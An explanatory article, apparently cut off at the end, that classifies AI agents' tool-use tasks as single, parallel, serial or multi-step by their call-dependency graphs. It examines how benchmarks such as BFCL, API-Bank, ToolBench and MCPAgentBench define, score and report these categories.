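# Classifying tool-use tasks for AI agents by call structure: single, parallel, serial and multi-step

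## Tool calls, steps and dependencies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by acting and then reading the results. Many of the agent's actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a named function, such as a weather lookup or a hotel booking, with stated arguments. A language model by itself produces only text. Tools give it access to current data and exact computation, and let it change things outside the conversation.

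Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks group tasks by the calls they need. For example, MCPAgentBench separates single, parallel, serial and multi-tool tasks. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early research mostly tested whether a model could pick the right tool and write one valid call, and that interest has since moved to coordinating many calls over a long task. The paper also criticizes researchers' loose use of terms such as "tool calling" and "orchestration". Researchers use even the plain word "step" loosely.

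### How a model calls a tool

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five stages. An application sends the model the user's request and definitions of the available functions. The model responds with a call. The application runs the function, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or further calls. A function definition contains a name, a description of what the function does and when to use it, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns the name of the weather function with "Paris" as the location. The application sends back 25 degrees Celsius, and the model writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris today.

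Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* makes the application, rather than the model, responsible for executing tool calls, and OpenAI's scheme divides the work in the same way. The model therefore cannot know a call's result until the application sends it back, and any later call that needs the result has to wait.

One response can contain several calls. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* gives the example of a user who asks for the weather and the time in San Francisco and New York. The application may run the calls simultaneously or one after another, but it returns all the results together in the next message.

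### Calls, steps and turns

A call is one request to run one function. A step is one model response and all the calls in it, so two weather lookups in the same response make two calls and one step. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before answering, which may take many steps.

*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes steps from turns in the same way, but usage varies. When OpenAI and Google describe several function calls in a single "turn", they mean a single response. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which predicts an agent's success from the record of its actions, counts each call as a step for two of its models but counts all the calls in one response as one step for a third. The choice made almost no difference to the predictions, with the two schemes agreeing within 0.01 on AUROC, a measure of how well a predictor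 ranks successes above failures.

The measured length of a task depends a good deal on whether one counts calls or steps. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents 145 tasks built on live South Korean public data services. The tasks need five calls on average and up to 14, and 59% involve parallel execution. Tasks with parallel execution have more calls than steps, because calls sent together count as one step.

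### A solution as a graph

Which calls can go out together depends on which calls need the results of others. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, put this into a compact definition. They represent a solution to a tool-use task as a directed graph

G = (C, E)

where C is the set of tool calls and E the set of dependencies between them. Each member of C is a function with its arguments filled in. Each member of E is an arrow (cᵢ, cⱼ), which means that call cⱼ depends on the result of call cᵢ. The arguments of a dependent call are then a function of the user's request x and of the results o that earlier calls returned:

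aⱼ = φⱼ(x, o₁, …, oₘ)

A call with no incoming arrow depends only on the request x. The arrows never form a loop, since a call cannot depend on its own result. Many benchmarks store at least the set C as a reference solution, meaning the calls their makers record as correct.

The two sets give four patterns. If C has one member, E is empty and the task needs a single call. If C has several members and E is empty, the calls are parallel. If E has members, at least some calls are serial, and the purely serial case is a chain. In *DIVE* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, n calls form a chain exactly when there are n − 1 arrows, with at most one arrow into any call and at most one out of it. All other tasks mix parallel and serial calls.

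A traveller's requests illustrate all four. "What is the weather in Paris?" needs one call. "What is the weather in Paris and London?" needs two, and neither lookup depends on the other, so E is empty. "Find me a hotel in Paris for Friday and book it" also needs two calls, but the booking function requires the hotel's ID, which the agent can get only from the search. E therefore holds one arrow, from the search to the booking. "Tell me the weather in Paris and London, and find and book a hotel in Paris" needs a mixture of four calls: two weather lookups with no dependencies, and a search followed by a booking that depends on it.

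The graph is not always known before the work begins. Some services in Kim and colleagues' tasks return many records, and the agent may then have to make another call for each one. If the traveller asks for the price of every available hotel in Paris, the size of C depends on how many hotels the search returns.

### Depth and the minimum number of steps

The depth of a task is the number of calls on the longest chain in its graph. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines depth this way and equates it with the smallest number of steps an agent must take in sequence.

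A task of depth d needs at least d steps, because two calls on the same chain cannot share a step when the later one needs a result that the model has not yet seen. The scheduling rule in *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that d steps are also enough. The rule issues every call that has no incoming arrow, deletes those calls from the graph, and repeats. The longest remaining chain always begins with a call that has no incoming arrow, so each round shortens it by one, and no calls remain after d rounds. In the mixed trip, the agent issues both weather lookups and the hotel search in the first round and the booking in the second. An agent may also work more slowly and issue the four calls one at a time. The counts below leave out the last response, in which the agent answers the user and calls no tools.

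| Request | Calls | Arrows | Depth | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather in Paris and London | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Find a hotel, then book it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weather in two cities; find and book a hotel | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weather in four cities | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Find a hotel, book it, fetch the invoice for that booking, pay that invoice | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

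Two calls can therefore have a depth of one or two, and the three requests with four calls have depths of one, two and four. Four calls can also have a depth of three, as in a question from Otani and colleagues that asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. One call looks up Google, another looks up Instagram, a third uses the Instagram result to find its parent company, and a fourth compares the two companies. The longest chain runs through Instagram and has three calls. Otani and colleagues also divide the number of calls by the depth and call the result breadth, which is the average number of calls per step on the fastest schedule. In this example, the breadth is 4/3.

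In real collections too, more calls do not necessarily mean more dependencies. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several training sets of tool-use conversations, using a language model to mark the dependencies. Conversations in the Nemotron set average more calls than those in ToolLLM (2.75 against 2.36) but fewer dependencies (0.12 against 0.31). In over 90% of the conversations in existing sets, the longest chain had a length of 0 to 2. A conversation with no dependencies scores 0, so the length evidently counts dependencies rather than calls. Shi and colleagues' own set, which they built around dependencies, averages 5.47 calls and 4.26 dependencies per conversation.

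### Data dependencies and ordering dependencies

In the hotel example, a value passes from one call to the next, which is a data dependency. In a similar customer service case from *AgentSkiller* (2026), a search returns a customer's identification number, and the function that fetches the customer's profile requires that number.

Matching values are weak evidence of such a link. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) tests whether the value first became available through the earlier call's result. Suppose a user names Paris, and the agent retrieves a weather report containing the word "Paris" and then searches for hotels there. The calls share a value, but the hotel search could have gone first because the user had already named the city.

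An ordering dependency holds when one call must follow another even though no value passes between them. Logging in is the standard example. In *AgentSkiller*, sensitive operations need an active session, which an earlier authorisation call opens. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide shows an agent overlooking such a dependency. The agent already has the file's name, report.md, but tries to read the file before the call that the read depends on has finished, and gets an error because the file does not exist yet.

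A task's category can depend on whether E includes ordering dependencies. Popescu and colleagues draw an arrow only where one call's output becomes another's input. Yue and colleagues also draw one where a call needs a state change that an earlier call made. For example, a user might ask an agent to log in and delete message 12, where the login returns nothing that the deletion uses. The calls are parallel under Popescu and colleagues' definition, because E is empty, but form a chain under Yue and colleagues' definition, because the deletion requires the user to be logged in.

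Some cases are hard to classify as either. In an example from Google, the user wants the thermostat set to 20°C if it is warmer than 20°C in London, and to 18°C otherwise. By the definitions above, this is an ordering dependency, because both possible settings come from the user and the forecast is never passed as an argument. Yet the agent must read the forecast before it can write the second call. Shi and colleagues allow for such cases by counting "control flow", in which one call supplies a logical premise for another, as well as parameter passing.

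An agent needs a new model response only when it must read a result before making the next call, as with the thermostat. By contrast, it could issue the login and the deletion in one response, and the calls would succeed if the application ran them in the order they appear, which Anthropic expressly permits. So for dependencies like the login, the minimum number of steps equals the depth only if the application doesn't guarantee the order of calls within a batch.

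Some interfaces also let dependent calls share a step. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) introduces a format in which a call can refer to the result of an earlier call in the same response, and the executing program fills in the value. The hotel search and the booking then fit into one step. A script can also combine dependent calls. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary calls with scripts that the model writes. A chain of two calls takes two model responses with ordinary calls, but only one script. Their experiment is a weaker demonstration than this suggests, because the functions were stand-ins that only returned their own arguments, and the model had to work out the intermediate value from its own knowledge. Both methods leave the dependency graph unchanged. The booking still depends on the search, and the depth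 is still two, but the agent needs fewer responses.

### Why benchmark designers sort tasks

A single overall success rate hides where an agent fails. Popescu and colleagues tested small models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, and two of them had similar overall scores. Qwen3-4B, after extra training on examples of tool calls, scored 56.7%, and Ouro-1.4B, without that training, scored 55.4%. On the simplest tasks, which need one call, Qwen3-4B scored 94.3% and Ouro-1.4B 65.3%. On tasks that need several independent calls to one function, Qwen3-4B scored only 2.5%, while Ouro-1.4B scored 35.0%. A developer whose users ask for one thing at a time would want Qwen3-4B, but the overall scores don't show how often it would fail on requests that need several calls to the same function.

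Call structure is one of several ways to break a score down, and it misses some failures. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) sorts responses by what went wrong, such as skipping a needed tool or calling it and then ignoring the result. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 16 percentage points in how often they used a needed tool correctly. On control questions that needed no tool, they differed by 89 points, largely because the Llama model called one anyway 78% of the time. A benchmark whose tasks all fit one of the four patterns could not have found the 89-point gap, because each pattern requires at least one call and the gap appears on tasks for which C is empty.

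## Berkeley's categories: functions offered and calls required

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) sorts its basic tasks by how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls the request needs. A program can mark these tasks without running any of the functions. This makes the benchmark practical because anyone can repeat the test cheaply and get the same marks, and a low score in one category points to a particular fault, such as choosing the wrong function. Two earlier benchmarks from 2023 sorted tasks along similar lines, but marking them was much more expensive or less certain.

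### API-Bank and ToolBench

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) began *API-Bank* by interviewing more than 500 people about what they wanted from a language model with tools. In these two benchmarks, "API" means a single function that the model can call. The users differed in two ways. Some had two or three APIs, while others had hundreds, too many to describe in the model's input. Some were happy to break a complex request into small ones that took one call each, while others expected the model to make all the calls itself.

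Crossing the two distinctions gives four conditions. Li and colleagues merged two of them, because when the model could see all of its few APIs, tasks with several calls were about as hard as tasks with one. That left three levels:

- Call: the model sees the available APIs and calls them.
- Retrieve+Call: the model has to find the right API first, and then makes one call.
- Plan+Retrieve+Call: the model has to find and call several APIs, one after another.

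At the second and third levels, the model starts with only a search function. It sends a few keywords and gets back the description of the best-matching API, and it must search again before each further call. Even a Retrieve+Call task therefore requires two serial calls, a search and then the API call. Because the levels vary both the number of available tools and the number of dependent calls, a low score at the second level could come from either.

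The levels also did not rank tasks by difficulty. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, got 63.66% of calls right at the first level, 37.04% at the second and 70.00% at the third. Li and colleagues wrote that performance falls as the required ability rises, which was true of GPT-3.5 (59.40%, 38.52% and 22.00%) but not of GPT-4. The upper two levels had only 50 test dialogues each, so the figures are rough, but the 33-point gap between GPT-4's second and third levels is unlikely to be due to chance. About two thirds of GPT-4's errors were failed searches. Another 18% were responses that the scoring program could not read, because GPT-4 sometimes made several calls at once, which the instructions did not allow. BFCL later required several calls at once in two of its categories.

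*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sorts tasks by where their tools come from. Its benchmark, ToolBench, uses 16,464 APIs from 3,451 tools on RapidAPI, an online marketplace. Group I1 holds tasks for one tool. Group I2 holds tasks for several tools from the same category, such as sports or weather. Group I3 holds tasks for several tools from the same collection, a narrower grouping by purpose that can include tools from different categories. *ToolWeaver* (2026), which still uses the three groups, gives the example of a trip-planning collection with tools for flights, hotels and maps.

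The groups reflect how Qin and colleagues produced the tasks. They drew two to five tools from one category or collection, because tools drawn at random from the whole marketplace had too little in common to fit into a natural request. They then took up to three APIs from each tool and had ChatGPT write requests that would need them. The labels therefore don't determine call structure. An I1 task can need several calls, because one tool can contain several APIs, and the calls in an I2 task may be parallel or serial.

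The groups also had no stable order of difficulty. When ChatGPT followed a single path through each task, it passed 37.8% of I1, 40.6% of I2 and 27.6% of I3, so I3 was the hardest. When it could abandon a path and try another, it passed 58.0%, 70.6% and 62.8%, so I1, the group of tasks with one tool, was the hardest.

Both benchmarks were hard to grade. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge instead of fixed reference solutions, because the live APIs change over time and a request can have infinitely many valid solutions. ChatGPT's verdicts on whether a task had succeeded matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. Li and colleagues compared the effects of the model's calls with those of reference calls. This required working APIs, and their engineers spent 98 person-days writing 73 of them. BFCL's basic tasks avoid both problems. They are narrow enough that the acceptable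 answers can be listed in advance, and the functions need only definitions because nobody has to run them.

### The four single-turn categories

The leaderboard comes from Gorilla, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The leaderboard's first version introduced the four categories below, according to *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the project's software package. All four are single-turn, meaning that the model receives one user message and a set of function definitions, and the scoring program marks its response. The table illustrates each category with a traveller's requests.

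| | One call required | Several calls required |
|---|---|---|
| One function offered | Simple. Offered: weather. "What is the weather in Paris?" | Parallel. Offered: weather. "What is the weather in Paris and London?" |
| Several functions offered | Multiple. Offered: weather, hotel search, currency conversion. "What is the weather in Paris?" | Parallel-multiple. Offered: weather, hotel search, currency conversion. "What is the weather in Paris, and how much is $100 in euros?" |

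Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example of a simple task. A user has been playing with a die that lands on six 60% of the time, and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function, which calculates binomial probabilities, and must call it with n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6. The model must work out which number in the story belongs to which argument, but it does not need to know the formula.

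A multiple task can have exactly the same request as a simple one, as in the left column of the table, but the model also sees distractors, which are functions the task does not need. "Multiple" thus means several candidate functions and one call. Popescu and colleagues emphasize this in their account of the benchmark. They also note that none of the four categories contains a dependency, so every task has a depth of one.

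The calls in these tasks don't depend on each other because BFCL grades the tasks without running any functions. The model therefore never receives a result, and the four categories have no notation for referring to one. Given a request to find a hotel and book it, the model could call the search function but not the booking function, which needs the search result.

Like API-Bank, BFCL classifies tasks by the calls required and the functions available, but it draws the categories differently. A "multiple" task in the original BFCL set offers only two to four functions, which API-Bank would count as few, so these tasks don't test whether a model can search a large set of tools. BFCL also separates tasks that require one call from those that require several when few functions are available, while API-Bank groups them together.

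### How the names mislead

A "multiple function" task requires only one function call, though most people would guess that it needs several. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, in version 25.8.0 of its documentation, correctly describes the parallel category as several calls in parallel, but wrongly describes the multiple category as several calls "in sequence". No single-turn category requires calls in sequence.

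The mistake could lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a travel company needs an assistant that finds a hotel and then books it. If its developers followed NVIDIA's description, they would compare models by their scores on "multiple" tasks. Those scores measure how well a model picks the weather function from a short list, and a model could get every task right and still be unable to carry a hotel's ID from one call to the next.

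*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) says that the benchmark evaluates "serial and parallel function calls". That description fits the whole leaderboard, which now includes longer tasks, but readers could easily mistake "serial" for the counterpart of "parallel" among the four categories. Terms from older benchmarks add to the confusion, since a "multi-tool" task in ToolBench needs several tools, whereas a "multiple" task in BFCL needs only one of the several functions offered.

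### Matching by syntax tree

BFCL grades a response by comparing its abstract syntax tree (AST) with a reference. A syntax tree breaks a line of code into its parts. Slides on the Gorilla project from a University of Washington course show the tree for a line that loads an image-recognition model. The parts of the function's name (torch, hub and load) form the trunk, and the arguments branch off below. Two calls that differ only in spacing have the same tree.

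The first stage turns the response into such a structure. Llama Stack's version of the BFCL scorer, which Meta adapted from version 3 of the benchmark, removes line breaks, adds square brackets around the response if they are missing, and parses the text as Python, Java or JavaScript. From get_weather(city="Paris") it extracts the function name get_weather and the argument city with the value Paris. For Python, it also does simple arithmetic, so p=60/100 becomes p=0.6. It keeps only named arguments, so from get_weather("Paris") it extracts the function name but not the city. A response that does not parse fails at once.

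The second stage compares the parsed call with the reference solution. For each argument, the reference holds a list of accepted values instead of a single one, which is why the folder of references has the name "possible_answer". A simple task has to pass five checks:

1. The response contains exactly one call.
2. The function name is the one in the reference.
3. Every required argument is there, and the model has not invented any.
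4. Each value has the right type. The text "5" fails where the definition asks for a whole number, although a whole number passes where a Python function expects a decimal.
5. Each value is on the list of accepted values. For text, the comparison ignores capital letters, spaces and some punctuation, so "April 1, 2024" matches "april 1 2024". The model may leave out an optional argument if the reference allows it.

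The weather function in NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation* has a city argument and an optional units argument that defaults to Celsius. Suppose the reference accepts "San Francisco" or "San Francisco, CA" for the city, and either "celsius" or nothing for the units. A call with "san francisco" and no units passes, but one with "SF" fails because the reference doesn't list it, even if a real weather service would accept it. The result depends on how completely the reference covers reasonable alternatives.

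A multiple task goes through the same five checks. The second is harder to pass because the model could name one of the distractors.

For parallel and parallel-multiple tasks, the program first checks that the model made the right number of calls. It then compares the first reference call with each of the model's calls until one passes all the checks on names, arguments, types and values. It sets that pair aside and moves on to the next reference call. The order of the model's calls doesn't matter, so if the reference has San Francisco and then New York, a response with New York first passes. A response with San Francisco twice has the right number of calls but fails because no call is left to match New York. Since the program never changes a pairing, it could in principle reject a correct set, but only if one of the model's calls satisfied two different reference calls.

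There is no partial credit, so a model that gets three out of four calls right scores the same as a model that makes none. That is harsh as a measure of skill, but reasonable from the point of view of a user who asked for four things. The rule also requires the model to make every call in the response being marked. A model that looks up San Francisco and waits for the result before looking up New York fails, although the user would eventually have had both answers.

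The two-by-two grid has no place for requests that need no call, so BFCL tests them separately. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate evaluation toolkit that runs the benchmark, gives an example in which the user wants the area of a triangle but the only available function calculates body mass index. The model should not call it. A refusal in plain English does not parse as a function call, so Llama Stack's code accepts any response it cannot parse, including an attempt to call the function that gets the syntax wrong. In the opposite test, where some function is relevant, any call that parses passes, even if it is the wrong one.

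### Scores and weights

The leading models have little room to improve on the four categories. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions that depend on a changing situation, and long tasks remained open problems. In their plain-language summary, they add that top models also struggle to decide when not to act. By August 2026, even a small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored between 89.5% and 96.0% on each of the four categories in Popescu and colleagues' tests.

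The leaderboard's second version added "live" tasks. *MetaTool* (2024) explains that users contributed these, while the maintainers designed the "non-live" tasks. The third version added conversations with several turns. The fourth, which Gorilla announced in July 2025, added web search and memory. Gorilla's March 2026 package release still lists it as the latest version. The weights and task counts below come from EvalScope, which runs the maintainers' package.

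| Part of version 4 | Tasks | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and memory ("agentic") | 665 | 40% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 800 | 30% |
| The four categories, non-live | 1,150 | 10% |
| The four categories, live | 1,351 | 10% |
| Requests that need no call ("hallucination") | 1,124 | 10% |

The four categories supply about half of the tasks but only a fifth of the overall score. The non-live part averages the four categories equally, so a model that failed every non-live parallel task would lose only 2.5 points overall. A developer whose product depends on parallel calls should therefore read the category score instead. Developers who run only part of the benchmark should also ignore the overall score, because Gorilla's software counts every skipped category as zero. A model tested only on the single-turn tasks in these four categories would score 20% overall even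 if it got them all right.

Of the 1,351 live tasks, 1,053 are multiple, 258 are simple, 24 are parallel-multiple and 16 are parallel. One mistake on a live parallel task moves that category's score by more than six points, so small differences between models there are not meaningful. Only 3% of the requests that users contributed need more than one call, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' Korean tasks involve parallel execution. Contributed requests are not a random sample of what people ask, but they suggest that many users mostly need a model to choose the right function and fill in its arguments.

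### What a high score establishes

The four categories test those two skills well, along with the ability to produce a complete set of independent calls, and they help to separate the skills. If a model does well on simple tasks, a low score on multiple tasks probably means it has trouble with distractors, and a low score on parallel tasks probably means it leaves out calls or cannot write several at once. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the categories differ in their requests as well as in the numbers of functions and calls. A stricter design would add distractors to a fixed set of requests, as in the left column of the traveller's table.

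The tasks also remain useful as a first check because they are easy to mark. Inspect Evals offers its version to catch problems with tool calling before a model moves to more complex evaluations, and by default it runs only one category of simple tasks. That category executes its functions. NVIDIA's documentation shows why most of BFCL avoids this, since a developer needs four separate API keys for the executable tasks that rely on outside services. EvalScope lists 22 groups of tasks for version 4, none of them from the executable set.

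The four categories are a useful first check, but they don't fully describe tool use. The maintainers' weighting reflects this, with 70% of the score going to conversations, web search and memory. A model can get full marks in all four categories without ever reading the result of a call, so the scores don't measure whether it can use one result to make the next call, notice an error message and try again, or turn what it finds into an answer for the user.

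## Single, parallel, serial and multi-tool tasks in MCPAgentBench

*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds serial tasks to the single and parallel tasks already in BFCL. Serial tasks test whether an agent carries a result from one call to the next. This requires tools that return results, so the researchers built simulated tools that return them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Developers have published thousands of MCP tools, and Liu and colleagues drew on the definitions of real ones for MCPAgentBench. Readers can easily confuse it with *MCP-AgentBench*, a separate benchmark by Guo, Xu and colleagues that has 188 tools and 600 queries in six categories.

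### What each category is meant to test

Liu and colleagues sort tasks by the number of calls, then split the two-call tasks into "dual parallel" tasks, whose calls are independent, and "dual serial" tasks, in which one call depends on the other.

- Single: one call. The agent has to select the right tool from a list.
- Parallel: two independent calls. The agent has to break the request into parts and plan to carry them out together.
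- Serial: two calls, the second dependent on the first. The agent has to reason over several steps and keep track of the state of the task.
- Multi-tool: more than two calls, which can combine the parallel and serial patterns.

Parallel and serial tasks both need exactly two calls, so the number of calls can't explain a difference between their scores. API-Bank's levels didn't allow this comparison. The multi-tool category is less informative because it can include both a chain of three calls and a set of three independent calls, and a low score doesn't show which kind caused it.

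MCPAgentBench also uses these names differently from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Every task in MCPAgentBench includes distractor tools, so a "single" task resembles a "multiple" task in BFCL, and a "parallel" task resembles a "parallel-multiple" one.

### How the tasks were built

Liu and colleagues collected hundreds of tasks and matched them with a pool of more than 20,000 MCP tools. The finished benchmark has 178 tasks and 141 simulated tools. About half the tasks come from daily life and half from professional work.

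Simulation avoids a problem that Qin and colleagues had with ToolBench, whose live services changed over time. A simulated tool keeps the name, description and arguments of a real one but needs no outside service, so a website outage can't cause a run to fail. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since live tools do go down and agents have to handle those failures.

For each task, the test program gives the agent a list of candidate tools containing the ones it needs plus distractors. The main experiments used lists of 20 tools, which makes selection harder than in BFCL's original "multiple" tasks, though the agent still chooses from only a small part of the whole pool.

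Each task has what Liu and colleagues call a "unique solution", meaning that only one set of calls, in one arrangement, counts as correct. A program can therefore grade the results without ChatGPT as a judge, but an agent gets no credit for reaching the user's goal by another route.

| Category | Calls per task | Daily tasks | Professional tasks | Approximate share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
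| Single | 1 | 30 | 30 | 18% |
| Parallel | 2 | 20 | 20 | 24% |
| Serial | 2 | 20 | 20 | 24% |
| Multi-tool | More than 2 | 20 | 18 | 35% |

The overall score weights each task by its number of calls, so the shares in the last column differ from the shares of tasks. The shares in the last column are estimates. They assume that multi-tool tasks average slightly more than three calls, the only average consistent with the overall and category scores of one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

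### Two scores for the same run

The Task Finish Score (TFS) measures whether the agent made the right calls, in any order. The Task Efficiency Finish Score (TEFS) also requires the arrangement in the reference solution. If Gᵢ is the set of reference calls for task i, and |Gᵢ| is the number of calls in it, the two scores are

TFS = 100 × Σ Fᵢ·|Gᵢ| / Σ |Gᵢ|

TEFS = 100 × Σ Eᵢ·|Gᵢ| / Σ |Gᵢ|

Fᵢ is 1 if the agent's calls are exactly those in Gᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Eᵢ is 1 if the agent also made those calls in the reference order, with parallel calls together in one step and serial calls in separate steps, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues ran each model four times on every task and averaged the results.

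Suppose a traveller asks for the weather in Paris and London. The reference solution has two weather calls in one step, so the task is worth two points.

| What the agent does | Points under TFS | Points under TEFS |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up Paris and London in one step | 2 | 2 |
| Looks up Paris, reads the result, then looks up London | 2 | 0 |
| Looks up Paris only | 0 | 0 |
| Asks which cities the service covers, then looks up Paris and London in one step | 0 | 0 |

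The traveller gets everything in the last run that they got in the first. The extra call was a sensible precaution, but the agent made three calls and the reference has only two, so it fails under both scores. An agent can therefore finish a task and still get no points under TFS, which makes the score stricter than its name implies.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) reports that GPT-5 averaged 11.5 calls on completed tasks that needed ten, and 22.0 on completed tasks that needed twenty. Its successful runs therefore used 10% to 15% more calls than necessary. Under TFS, any successful run with an unnecessary call would count as a failure. A two-call task leaves less room for unnecessary calls than a twenty-call task, but an agent can still get a low TFS because it is cautious rather than incompetent.

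Weighting by calls makes the longer tasks dominate the overall score. An agent that completed all 60 single tasks and no others would finish 34% of the tasks but score only about 18. One could argue that longer tasks deserve more weight because they involve more work, but this weighting also makes the overall score depend heavily on the 38 multi-tool tasks, the category whose structure is least clear.

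### Which tasks agents finish

Liu and colleagues tested eleven models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall TFS, at 71.6, followed by o3 at 66.0 and GLM-4.6 at 65.1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 48.1. The table gives the eleven models' mean TFS in each category.

| Category | Daily tasks | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 90.5 | 85.2 |
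| Parallel | 74.8 | 62.4 |
| Serial | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Multi-tool | 48.6 | 34.9 |

These means are calculated from the individual models' scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't match the eleven rows above them. The printed TEFS averages could be means of twelve models' scores but not of eleven, so they probably include a model that the tables leave out.

In both domains, single tasks are the easiest, followed by parallel, serial and multi-tool tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that difficulty rises with the number of calls and that serial tasks are harder than parallel ones.

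Part of the decline comes from having more calls to get right, since an agent scores only if every call is correct. If each call in a daily task succeeded independently at the rate for single tasks, agents would finish 82% of two-call tasks and 74% of three-call tasks. They actually finished 75% of the parallel tasks, 69% of the serial tasks and 49% of the multi-tool tasks. For professional tasks, the same calculation gives 73% for two calls and 62% for three, while the actual rates were 62%, 49% and 35%. The rest of the drop may come from the difficulty of coordinating calls, or from agents making extra calls on longer tasks, which the scoring forbids.

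The gap between parallel and serial tasks is less certain. In the daily domain it is 5.8 points, and each task counts for five points in a category of 20, so one or two unusual tasks could produce the gap. The 13.8-point gap in the professional domain is more substantial. Individual models also depart from the general order. GLM-4.6, for example, did better on daily serial tasks than on daily single ones, which would be odd if serial tasks required everything that single tasks do and more.

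The models scored lower on professional tasks than on everyday ones in every category. The gap was about 5 points for single tasks, which require choosing one tool, and 20 for serial tasks, which require two dependent calls. A label such as "serial" therefore seems to cover tasks of quite different difficulty.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of candidate tools for three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B. TEFS fell slightly as the list grew, although DeepSeek did a little better with 20 tools than with 10. Distractor tools therefore seem to be a minor source of difficulty, which fits the high scores on single tasks, where the model mainly has to pick the right tool. Model size had a clearer effect. Within the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, larger models generally scored higher, although scores dipped at the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

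### Parallel tasks and the efficiency score

The two scores differ widely on parallel tasks. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini often made both correct calls, but all three have a TEFS of zero on both daily and professional parallel tasks. Each model made 160 attempts, four at each of 40 tasks, and never made the two correct calls in a single step. When these models succeeded, they evidently made one call, waited for the result, and then made the other.

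Liu and colleagues interpret the zeros as a serious and widespread deficit in calling tools in parallel, but their own results count against its being widespread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same score on parallel tasks under TFS and TEFS, so whenever it made the right two calls, it made them together. The reported average TEFS for daily parallel tasks is 47.1, which includes three zeros. If the average covers twelve models, the other nine average about 63.

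GPT-5 can issue many calls at once. Patel and colleagues gave it 32 requests that each needed between 7 and 48 independent calls in one step, and with ordinary tool calling it produced the complete set for 71.9% of them. It should therefore be able to make two weather lookups in parallel. A score of zero looks more like the result of a fixed habit or an interface setting than an inability to make parallel calls. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models* listed parallel tool calls as unsupported for o3 and o4-mini in 2025.

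An agent that never issues two calls together can't earn points for parallel tasks under TEFS, and these make up about 24% of the total. It also gets no points for any multi-tool task whose reference solution has a parallel step. The overall score of o3 fell by 28.5 points between TFS and TEFS, the largest drop of any model, which took it from second place to well outside the top three. The top three under TEFS were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 57.7, GLM-4.6 with 54.4 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct with 51.8.

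The same zeros also lower two efficiency measures. Token efficiency is the number of TEFS points earned per thousand output tokens (the units of text that a model writes), and time efficiency is the number earned per minute. GPT-5 came last on both, and Liu and colleagues infer that its long reasoning does not turn into results. But GPT-5 gets no points for a parallel task however briefly it reasons, so a terse model that called tools the same way would also score low on both. Dividing TFS by the number of tokens would be a better test of whether the reasoning was worthwhile. Liu and colleagues also caution that network delays and the region where the test is run affect the timings.

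Some multi-tool tasks appear to be longer serial tasks with no parallel part. The model o4-mini never completed a parallel task in the reference arrangement, yet it earned a TEFS of 10.00 on daily multi-tool tasks and 11.11 on professional ones. If it also made its calls one at a time on multi-tool tasks, the ones it completed in the reference arrangement must have had one call per step. There would be at least two such tasks in each domain.

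### Do the serial tasks need the first result?

In a serial task, the second call is supposed to depend on the first. If an agent sent a hotel search and a booking together, it would have to guess the hotel's ID. The booking would almost certainly not match the reference, and the run would fail under both TFS and TEFS. So the two scores should be practically equal for a two-call task with a real data dependency, because an agent that makes the right calls must have made them in the right order.

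On daily serial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.25 under TFS and 51.25 under TEFS. Liu and colleagues explain that the model calls tools in parallel wherever it can and wrongly did so here. This accounts for the low TEFS but makes the high TFS puzzling. If Claude sent the two calls together, it wrote the second before seeing the result of the first, yet the second call still matched the reference.

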